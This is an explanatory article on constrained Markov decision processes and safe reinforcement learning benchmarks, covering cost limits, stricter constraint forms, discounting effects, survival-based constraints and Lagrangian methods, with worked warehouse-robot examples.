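# Constrained Markov decision processes and safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning

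## Rewards, costs and cost limits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping one or more separately counted costs within set limits. Researchers use CMDPs to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, the cost measures how often or how badly it does something dangerous, and the limit is the amount of cost the agent's designers will accept. Benchmark suites such as Safety Gym (2019), Safety-Gymnasium (2023) and CRAX (2026) supply simulated robots and tasks in this form so that researchers can compare learning methods by reward and cost.

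### A robot among hazards

In one benchmark task, a small robot moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. A green circle marks its goal. Other circles mark hazards, which the robot should avoid but can physically drive through. Each time it reaches the goal, a new one appears somewhere else, until time runs out. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced this task as part of Safety Gym, and CRAX contains a version of it.

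At each time step the world is in some *state*, which includes the robot's position, direction and speed, and the locations of the goal and the hazards. The robot takes an *action*, here a setting for each of its two motors, and the simulator computes the next state. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state. In current work the policy is a neural network whose input is the robot's sensor readings, which contain a little less information than the full state. After each step the environment gives a reward, which includes a bonus for moving towards the goal and another for reaching it. An *episode* is one complete run from a new random layout, and the *return* is the total reward collected in it.

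Learning starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm repeatedly runs the policy and makes the actions that led to high returns more likely, over millions of steps. If the reward doesn't account for hazards, nothing in training discourages the policy from entering them. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots one episode from each of two trained robots. The robot trained with PPO, a common algorithm that ignores costs, cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The robot trained with CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost, went around most of the hazards and reached 31. One episode of each proves little about the two algorithms, but it illustrates the trade-off between reaching goals and avoiding hazards.

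### The problem in symbols

A CMDP adds costs and limits to an ordinary Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. In notation close to that of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the parts are:

- $S$, the set of states, and $A$, the set of actions;
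- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $r(s, a)$, the reward;
- $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the cost functions, one for each kind of behaviour the designer wants to limit;
- $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the cost limits, one for each cost.

Write $\pi$ for a policy and $T$ for the last step of an episode. The expected return and the expected episodic cost are

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

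where the expectation averages over the random layouts, any chance in the transitions and the policy's own random choices. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i\;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A limit changes the solution only when it is *binding*, meaning that the best unconstrained policy would exceed it. For example, if the best unconstrained policy drives recklessly and has an average cost of 15 per episode, a limit of 25 does not change the solution.

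Theoretical work, including the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, usually multiplies the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. This keeps endless sums finite but gives later accidents less weight: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard entered at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one entered at the start. Ray and colleagues use an undiscounted sum. Tomilin and colleagues define their problem with a discount but report undiscounted totals, so the published episodic cost in both suites weights every step equally. Both suites also use a single cost limit. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, but Ray and colleagues combine these into one in their experiments. The environment does not provide a value for the limit $d$, so a person has to choose it.

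The mathematics of CMDPs is older than its use in machine learning. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which draws its examples from engineering. The publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. When the states are few enough to list and the transition probabilities are known, a linear program solves the problem exactly. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues cite work on such tabular and linear cases going back to the 1980s, and call the use of deep networks on large continuous problems relatively new. In 2006, Geibel proposed three learning methods that didn't need a known model, for problems with two criteria, in *Reinforcement Learning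 for MDPs with Constraints*. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method for neural-network policies, followed in 2017. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed the CMDP as the common formalism for the field and released Safety Gym with it.

### Unsafe steps and limit violations

Informally, "violation" can mean two things. An *unsafe step* is a time step on which the agent incurs a cost, for example because the robot is inside a hazard. A *limit violation* is an average episodic cost above $d$. Kushwaha and colleagues use the word in both senses, and confusing them can make a modest result look impressive.

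By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and 0 to every other step, so the episodic cost is the number of unsafe steps. In some CRAX tasks, the cost increases as the robot goes deeper into a hazard, so it is no longer a count. Under a limit of 25, a policy is feasible even though it averages 20 unsafe steps per episode. It would also count as safe in the results of Tomilin and colleagues, who call a policy safe when its episodic cost stays below 25. Because the limit applies to the average, a single episode can exceed it without violating the constraint. Where this is too lax, stricter constraints can cap the cost of single steps or the probability of a bad episode.

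The two notions are equivalent when $d = 0$. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that unsafe steps have probability zero. Benchmark designers rarely set the limit to zero, and Gu and colleagues warn that doing so can leave the agent with very little reward.

### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

Kushwaha and colleagues define the aim of safe reinforcement learning as high performance with the constraints satisfied during both training and deployment. The optimisation problem above constrains only the policy that solves it, whereas a training run passes through a long series of policies, most of them worse. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to explore safely or to judge how safely an agent explored.

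The difference matters when mistakes during training can cause harm. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark suite, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random near people when it starts learning to assemble widgets. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate. They designed their benchmark with that in mind.

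The *cost rate* is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of environment steps. It can differ between runs whose final policies have the same episodic cost. Suppose two runs both end with a policy that averages 20 unsafe steps per episode, but one averaged 200 for the first half of its episodes and 20 for the second, while the other averaged 20 throughout. If all episodes are equally long, the first run had five and a half times as many unsafe steps during training.

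### Why a limit and not a fixed penalty

A simpler way to discourage hazards is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a chosen weight $w$, from the reward at every step and train as usual on the result. Ray and colleagues raise two objections. First, a designer who knows what level of safety she wants cannot work out the right weight before running the algorithm. Too small a weight gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may prevent the agent from learning anything useful. Second, a fixed weight does not account for a requirement to stay safe during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy.

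OpenAI illustrates the first objection with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed, a high enough fare makes reckless driving profitable. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

Training with a weighted cost penalty can produce a policy whose cost is far from the limit. In the hazard robot example, suppose the direct policy reaches 33 goals at an episodic cost of 40, and the cautious one reaches 31 at a cost of 10. (The goal counts are from CRAX; the costs are invented.) With one unit of reward per goal, the penalised scores are $33 - 40w$ and $31 - 10w$, which are equal at $w = 1/15$, or about 0.067. The direct policy scores higher at $w = 0.06$ and the cautious one at $w = 0.07$, so the cost drops from 40 to 10 between those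 weights. With a limit of 25, the best combination of the two is to drive directly in half the episodes, which gives 32 goals at a cost of 25. No weight makes this mixture score higher than both pure policies. At $w = 1/15$ it ties with them and with every other mixture of the two, including those that exceed the limit.

Csaba Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a weighted sum of rewards can replace the constraints if the weights are right. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal deterministic policy, while a CMDP may have only random ones, so in general adding up a CMDP's rewards does not turn it into an equivalent ordinary problem with the same states and actions. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a stronger result for a problem where solutions cannot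 be mixed. They minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a set level. Every weight except 1 gives a solution at one end of the range, and at 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives the true solution, which lies between them.

Even when a good weight exists, it has to be found by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs of a bisection search to find a weight that removed half the parameters of a classification network. In another experiment, they tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude and none reached the required level, while a method that adjusted the weight during training reached it for 15 of 20 step sizes. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked. Neither experiment involves reinforcement learning, but the CRAX results are similar. PPO with the cost simply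 subtracted from the reward stayed under the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks, three of the eight at the middle level and two of the eight hardest. A version of PPO with an adjustable weight stayed under the limit on seven, eight and eight tasks at those levels, though it earned little reward in doing so.

A limit on the final policy leaves behaviour during training as open as a fixed penalty weight does, which weakens the objection about training. To close this gap, Ray and colleagues separately require the algorithm to satisfy the constraint while it explores. A stated limit does, however, give anyone a number to check the cost against at every stage of training. Ramirez and colleagues make a related point about accountability, which is that raising a limit from 25 to 50 visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight looks like tuning.

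Ray and colleagues also argue for keeping prohibitions separate from the task because the same prohibitions can carry over to other tasks. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They offer this as a conjecture, and it depends on a well-written cost function, which is no easier to guarantee than a well-written reward.

Many engineers still use penalties, mostly because a penalty leaves one number to maximise, which standard training code can do without modification. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes bridge maintenance planners, one of them covering 200 bridges, that penalise overspending. It adds that the learned policy can still overspend if nobody tunes the penalty carefully. In robotics, according to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation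 for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), terms that discourage power use and jerky joint commands are "almost universally implemented as penalties". Ramirez and colleagues would mostly accept the robotics practice, since they object to penalties only for non-negotiable requirements. Smooth motion is a preference, and a little more jerkiness may be acceptable in return for a little more speed. Penalties are harder to justify for a fixed budget, because staying within it is a requirement.

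The two approaches are also less distinct than the argument suggests. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on walking robots, classes both fixed and adaptive penalty weights as constrained reinforcement learning. Many constrained algorithms subtract a weighted cost from the reward, but they raise the weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, when cost is above the limit and lower it when cost is below.

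Multi-objective learning also keeps reward and cost separate, but it tries to improve both and often produces a range of policies, each best for a different trade-off. Ray and colleagues prefer constraints because they think a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This is true of a load limit on a beam, but it fits the hazard robot less well. A policy that spends five steps inside a hazard is surely safer than one that spends twenty, yet under a cost limit of 25 both are feasible and the CMDP ranks them by return alone.

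## What a limit on average cost permits

Suppose a robot has two routes across a warehouse. The fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 60, the slow route earns 4 at a cost of 5, and the limit on average cost is 25. A robot that always uses the same route must take the slow one and earns 4. A CMDP also lets the robot choose its route at random at the start of each episode. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$, its average cost is $60p+5(1-p)$, which reaches 25 at $p=20/55$, or about 36%. Its average reward is then $4+6p$, about 6.2, and no policy within the limit earns more.

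Each episode under this policy costs either 5 or 60, and more than a third cost 60, which is over twice the limit of 25.

### Solving a small CMDP exactly

The unknowns in the linear program for a small CMDP are the entries of the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there. Let $q_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. With discount factor $\gamma$, the definition in Szepesvári's post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* amounts to

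$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[q_0(s,a)+\gamma\,q_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 q_2(s,a)+\cdots\big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1, so each is a share of the agent's (discounted) time. The expected return is a complicated function of the policy but a simple weighted sum of these shares, and so is the expected cost. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the problem becomes

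$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d.$$

The equations, one per state, keep the shares consistent by requiring the time spent in a state to match the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. The last line is the cost limit. A standard solver finds the best $x$. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. The warehouse problem is a small case with two unknowns, the shares of fast and slow episodes, which must add up to 1.

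The number of constraint rows in the linear program explains why the best policy may have to be random. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of rows. Without a cost limit, there is one row per state, as the lecture chapter *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) explains. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, each needs at least one positive unknown, so each has exactly one and the policy is deterministic. A cost limit adds a row, which allows one more positive unknown, so the policy may randomize between two actions in one state.

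*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run average cost, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* similarly shows that in discounted problems with $M$ constraints, even with infinitely many states, an optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy uses. The benchmarks have one limit, so in theory randomising between two actions in one state would be enough.

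Requiring a deterministic policy lowers the reward in the warehouse from 6.2 to 4. It also makes the problem harder to solve. Szepesvári shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, because the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once can be reduced to it. But he concedes in the same post that randomising is hard to defend in practice. If a website randomly picks what a customer sees, or an autonomous car randomly picks what it does, someone will ask who is accountable for the outcome.

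### Cheap episodes pay for expensive ones

Even a deterministic policy can spread its cost unevenly across episodes. In benchmark tasks the layout changes from one episode to the next, and the best policy under an average limit accepts more cost in the layouts where doing so gains the most reward. A robot that drives straight through the hazards on crowded floors and avoids them on open ones may stay well within the limit.

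*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* isolates this effect in a two-state example. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. Its safety score must average at least zero across episodes. Starting on the right adds 1 to the score, staying on the left adds 0, and moving from left to right subtracts 1 but earns a reward. If half the episodes start on the left, the agent can always move. If three quarters do, it must stay put in two out of three of them, and if all do, it can never move. The best action on the left therefore depends on how often episodes start on the right, even though the left state itself is the same in every case.

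Tomilin and colleagues define CRAX with a stricter condition, requiring expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state. However, their results give the average cost over 128 evaluation episodes. If half the layouts had a cost of 45 and the other half 5, the reported cost would be 25, even though the policy would break the condition on every layout with a cost of 45.

With an average limit, a plan that is optimal at the start of an episode can also stop being optimal partway through. Ordinary dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the agent reaches. Once the warehouse robot has set off on the fast route, the cost ahead of it is about 60, so anyone who solved the problem again from that point with the same limit of 25 would reject the original plan. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes*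 (1996) gives an example in which the only optimal policy violates the principle in this way. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) restores a form of the principle by letting the constraint change at later states. In the warehouse, the limit would become 60 on the fast route and 5 on the slow one.

Haviv adds that sample-path constraints avoid the problem, because they require the long-run average cost of a single run to stay within the limit with probability 1. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* finds that sample-path and expected-cost constraints are equivalent for some classes of problem but lead to different policies in many others. A robot that tosses its coin before every trip will average 25 in the long run, while one that tosses it once and keeps the chosen route has the same expected cost but a 36% chance of a long-run average of 60.

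Trained agents show the same spread. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained an agent on CarGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car-like robot drives to goals among hazards. The limit on average cost varied from episode to episode during training and was set at 25 for testing. The agent's average cost in testing was 24.4, but 36.4% of episodes went over 25, by coincidence the same share as in the warehouse. The average cost of those episodes was 46.

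In principle, some episodes could cost far more than the average. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of 25 guarantees only that at most a fraction $25/C$ of episodes cost $C$ or more (Markov's inequality). In one of every 40 episodes, a robot could spend all 1,000 steps inside a hazard and still meet the limit if the other 39 cost nothing.

### Stricter constraints

Ray and colleagues mention three ways to tighten a CMDP: limits on the probability of a bad episode, on the average cost of the worst episodes, and on the cost in each state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven forms of constraint, including budgets that hold with probability 1. The table applies the main types to the warehouse, with $C$ for the total cost of an episode and $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$. For the per-step row, we assume that both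 routes take 1,000 steps and spread their cost evenly. The thresholds of 5% and one tenth are illustrative.

| Constraint | Formula | Policy with 36% fast trips | Most fast trips allowed | Reward then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 25$ | Passes, at exactly 25 | 36.4% | 6.2 |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr(C>25)\le 0.05$ | Fails, at 0.36 | 5% | 4.3 |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\le 25$ | Fails, at 60 | 3.6% | 4.2 |
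| Per-step cap | $\Pr(c_t\le 0.025)=1$ for all $t$ | Fails, fast trips cost 0.06 a step | None | 4 |
| Almost-sure budget | $\Pr(C\le 25)=1$ | Fails | None | 4 |

A chance constraint limits the fraction of bad episodes, regardless of how bad they are. It would still allow the same 5% of trips to take the fast route if that route's cost were 600.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does respond to severity. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, which also equals

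$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Under the 36% policy, every episode in the worst tenth costs 60. To bring that tenth down to an average of 25, the robot must cut its fast trips to 3.6% of all episodes. With $\alpha=1$ the worst fraction is the whole set, and the constraint is the ordinary average limit again.

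If a per-step cap applies to the *expected* cost, the 36% policy satisfies it because its expected cost is 0.025 at every step. If the cap applies to the actual cost and the environment assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, as Safety Gym does by default, any cap below 1 rules out all unsafe steps, including the five on the slow route, and a cap of 1 rules out none.

Under an almost-sure budget, the warehouse robot can take only the slow route. In a longer task, an agent could do better by taking more risks until it has used most of the budget and driving carefully after that. To do this, it needs to know how much of the budget it has used, so methods for this constraint, such as Sauté RL, add the remaining budget to the state.

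Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, go further and argue for a limit of zero wherever a cost stands for a catastrophe. They accept positive limits for things like battery charge or wear, but not for collisions, and they think a limit of 25 confuses the problem statement with a tuning parameter. The warehouse would have no feasible policy under their rule. In their experiments, no method came close to perfect safety on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, even with the limit set to zero. On the second level of the Point Goal task, their own algorithm incurred no cost in 68% of episodes. Its average cost was 18, which would count as safe under the customary limit of 25, even though the remaining episodes must have averaged about 56.

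They also gave the older methods a looser cost limit of 15 to see how much it would raise reward. On the easier tasks the policies became much less safe with no substantial gain in reward, and on the harder ones reward rose modestly. The warehouse robot, by contrast, loses a third of its reward when the constraint becomes strict, so the reward lost to a strict constraint varies a great deal with the task. Wachi and colleagues expect policies whose constraints hold with probability 1 to be safer but usually to earn less reward.

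### Which constraints convert into others

Wachi and colleagues also work out how their seven forms relate. One form *transforms* into another if every constraint in the first form can be rewritten in the second with exactly the same feasible policies. One form *conservatively approximates* another if every policy feasible under the first also satisfies the second, though the first may exclude some policies that the second allows.

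Per-step constraints whose caps can change over time are the most general. Limits on expected total cost, and on expected visits to unsafe states, can be rewritten as caps on the expected cost of each step. Almost-sure budgets and fixed per-step caps can be rewritten as changing caps that hold with probability 1. The proof works by tracking the remaining budget. Without discounting, an episode stays within a budget of 25 if and only if no step costs more than what is left. For example, after the agent has spent 20, the cap on the next step is 5.

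These transformations are less practical than they sound because a designer can't compute a schedule of caps before training and give it to a per-step algorithm. The definitions treat the caps as numbers given in advance, but the caps in the proof aren't fixed. For an almost-sure budget, they depend on the cost so far in the current episode, and for an expected total, they depend on the policy itself.

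The conservative approximation is easier to use. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, limiting average episodic cost to 0.05 therefore ensures that no more than 5% of episodes touch a hazard. This limit also rejects some policies that meet the 5% target. For example, a policy that spends 60 steps in a hazard once in a hundred episodes touches hazards in only 1% of them, but its average cost is 0.6. The bound is useless at the usual benchmark limit of 25, because a probability can never exceed 1.

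An almost-sure budget of 25 implies an average of at most 25, but the converse fails in the warehouse example. The difference matters when choosing software because Wachi and colleagues find that the algorithms in popular libraries mostly address either expected totals or almost-sure budgets.

### Discounted and undiscounted limits

The linear program above uses discounted cost, while the benchmarks report undiscounted cost. A robot that incurs 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 25. Discounted at $\gamma=0.99$, the same behaviour costs

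$$0.025\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\approx 2.5.$$

An algorithm that compared discounted cost with a limit of 25 would let this robot incur a total cost of 250 per episode before the limit became binding.

Lowering the discounted limit to 2.5 corrects only the steady case, because the discounted total depends on when the costs occur. Suppose the fast route has 60 unsafe steps and the slow route has 5, each with a cost of 1. The fast route meets the limit if its unsafe steps all come at the end of a 1,000-step episode, where their discounted cost is about 0.004, and the slow route exceeds it if its unsafe steps all come at the beginning, where their discounted cost is 4.9.

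Tomilin and colleagues treat the undiscounted averages they report for CRAX as estimates of the discounted quantities in its constraint. The two can differ by a factor of ten, as the steady robot shows. The discounted average is never the larger of the two, because discounting only shrinks a non-negative cost. A policy with an undiscounted average below 25 therefore also meets a discounted limit of 25, but a policy that counts as unsafe in CRAX, with an average of 40 for instance, might meet that limit too. Training with a discounted limit and reporting undiscounted cost thus tests the algorithm on a different problem from the one it solved.

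Moghimi and Ávila Pires faced the same choice when they gave their agent a running total of the costs it had incurred. A discounted total has to be divided by $\gamma$ at each step, which inflates early costs. By step 1,000, with $\gamma=0.99$, a cost from the first step has been multiplied by about 23,000. The version of their agent with the discounted total did substantially worse than all the others, so they left the total undiscounted, even though the agent's estimates of future reward and cost were still discounted.

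### Charging only for the excess

Their main proposal changes what the constraint measures. For a budget $b$, they require

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)_+\big]\le 0.$$

An episode within the budget contributes nothing to this average, and an episode over it contributes the excess. The formula is an example of a utility-constrained MDP, which limits the average of some function of the total cost. The 36% policy has an expected excess of $\tfrac{20}{55}\times 35$, or about 12.7, so it violates the constraint.

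An excess can't be negative, so its average is zero only if the probability of an episode exceeding the budget is zero. In theory, the constraint is therefore an almost-sure budget. In practice, Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small positive tolerance, partly because it may be impossible to satisfy a limit of exactly zero with strict inequality. With a tolerance of 1, the warehouse robot could take the fast route in one episode out of 35.

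Each training episode starts with a new budget drawn from between 0 and 30, and the agent sees how much is left. One trained agent can work under any budget in that range, and a designer can see how much reward the agent loses under each budget before choosing one. On CarGoal1, with a budget of 25, four versions of the agent compare as follows.

| Constraint in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those |
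|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, agent not shown its spending | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, varied budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, varied budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess cost, budget always 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Both agents trained on excess cost go over the budget far less often. Compared with the plain CMDP learner in the first row, the agent with varied budgets has a 9% lower return, and the agent with a fixed budget has an 18% lower return. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that stricter constraints can also improve results under the ordinary average criterion, and their method beat the older ones on all sixteen navigation tasks they tried. They acknowledge that part of this advantage comes from other design choices, such as a network that predicts the whole distribution of future cost. For the task in the table, the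 first row is evidence against their suggestion, since the plain learner satisfied the average limit and had the highest return of the four.

A single limit also lets the agent trade one kind of danger for another. CarGoal2 adds together the costs of entering hazards, touching vases and setting them in motion. With a separate limit of 15 on each cost, the agent reached a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. With one limit on the combined cost, it reached a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2.

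### Survival instead of a budget

Adding up cost makes little sense for some signals. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) train simulated human bodies to walk, with limits on joint torque and on how hard the foot strikes the ground. A step that exceeds a limit is a sign that the gait is deteriorating, and an earlier good step does not make up for it.

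One approach replaces the budget with an imaginary risk of termination. At each step the process continues with probability $e^{-\lambda c_t}$, where $\lambda$ sets how severe a violation is. Reward counts only until the imaginary termination, though the simulation itself carries on. To implement this, the learning algorithm multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by the continuation probability. With $\lambda=0.2$, a step with a cost of 1 reduces the value of its own reward and all later rewards by 18%.

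The constraint requires the process to survive until a random time $T$ with at least a chosen probability. $T$ equals $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which reproduces ordinary discounting. The survival probability is $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda G}]$, where $G$ is the cost accumulated by time $T$, whereas a discounted CMDP limits $\mathbb{E}[G]$.

Average cost can be a poor guide to survival probability, because the exponential flattens out. Once a run has accumulated so much cost that survival is almost impossible, further cost barely changes the probability of survival. Milosevic and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the survival probability stays fixed while average cost grows without bound.

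To find out when the two do agree, they define the *violation-depth profile*

$$\Omega(b)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{G_t\ge b\}\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the cost accumulated up to step $t$ and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the discounted amount of time the agent spends with an accumulated cost of at least $b$. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the area under the profile is the average cost. The survival probability depends on the same curve but weights it by $e^{-\lambda b}$, so the deep end hardly counts. If the profile has the form $e^{-b/\tau}/(1-\gamma)$, a single number $\tau$ fixes both quantities. Average cost is then $\tau$, survival is $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$, and a cost limit $d$ is equivalent to a survival probability of at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$.

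The warehouse does not have this profile. With $\lambda=0.05$ and survival measured, for simplicity, at the end of each episode, a limit of 25 becomes a required survival probability of 0.44. The policy with 36% fast trips passes with 0.51, and the robot could raise its share of fast trips to 46%, at an average cost of 30, and still pass. A policy that cost exactly 25 in every episode would fail, with a survival probability of 0.29. For a given average cost, a survival constraint thus favours policies that concentrate the cost in a few very costly episodes, which is the opposite of what a CVaR constraint does.

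The approach worked well on the walking task. With a 90-muscle body, its best gait was about as realistic as that of an established method, and it took 21 million steps to learn instead of 90 million. Results on Safety-Gymnasium were mixed. The profiles of unconstrained policies came closest to the required form for two running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. On CarButton, where a car-like robot presses buttons among hazards, the profile was exponential but had the wrong height, and with a fixed $\lambda$ the agent either exceeded the cost limit or collected very little reward. On PointGoal, neither of the two survival methods met the limit after one million steps. After three million, one averaged a cost of 23.3, with a spread of 11.4.

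The discounting mismatch may also affect these tests. Milosevic and colleagues convert the benchmark's limit into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$, which is correct for a discounted limit. With $d=25$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is 0.25 per step, while an undiscounted total of 25 over 1,000 steps allows an average of only 0.025 per step. Where a system needs a guarantee at every step, they recommend methods such as shielding, which blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them. They do not present survival as a substitute for a cost budget.

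## How the compared algorithms enforce a cost limit

Solving a CMDP by linear programming requires a list of all states and the probability of every transition. A simulated robot's positions and speeds are continuous, so its states can't be listed, and the learning algorithm has only sampled transitions to work from. The algorithms in the benchmark tables therefore start from a random neural-network policy and improve it in small steps. They differ mainly in how the cost limit affects each step.

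Nearly all of the compared algorithms estimate the same quantities. A *critic* is a second network that predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given state, and constrained methods usually train another critic for cost. The *advantage* $A_r(s,a)$ of an action is the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the policy's average in that state, and $A_c(s,a)$ is the same for cost. An ordinary algorithm makes actions with a high $A_r$ more probable, while a constrained one also needs a rule for how much weight to give $A_c$.

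### A price for cost

Lagrangian methods combine reward and cost into one number, using a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes $\mathcal L$ as low as one likes. If the policy is feasible, the lowest possible value is $J_r$ itself, at $\lambda=0$. Choosing the policy with the highest lowest value therefore gives back the constrained problem:

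$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda).$$

In practice, algorithms work on the *dual problem*, which reverses the order to $\min_\lambda\max_\pi$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$.

In the warehouse example, a fast trip has a Lagrangian value of $10-35\lambda$ and a slow trip $4+20\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the larger of the two falls until the routes tie at $\lambda=6/55$, about 0.109, and then rises. Its minimum, 6.18, is also the average reward of the best feasible policy, which takes the fast route in 36% of episodes. The multiplier at the tie equals the average reward gained by raising the limit by 1, because the robot could then take the fast route in another 1/55 of its episodes and earn 6 more reward each time.

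The two orders do not always give the same value. If the robot had to use the same route in every episode, the best feasible reward would be 4, but the dual problem would still give 6.18. The difference of 2.18 is the *duality gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if policies may randomise, rewards and costs are bounded, and some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). The proof treats the best achievable return as a function of the limit. This function is concave because, for any two policies, there is a third whose return and cost lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs. A straight line can therefore touch the function from above at the limit $d$, and the slope of that line is the multiplier.

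The theorem does not cover a limit of zero, because no policy has a negative average cost. An uncertain environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in a range, and the gap vanishes only when the range shrinks to a point. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the network can approximate every policy well. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the action probabilities changes the occupancy measure by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Paternain's result concerns only which policies a network can represent, so training may still fail to find the best one for a given $\lambda$.

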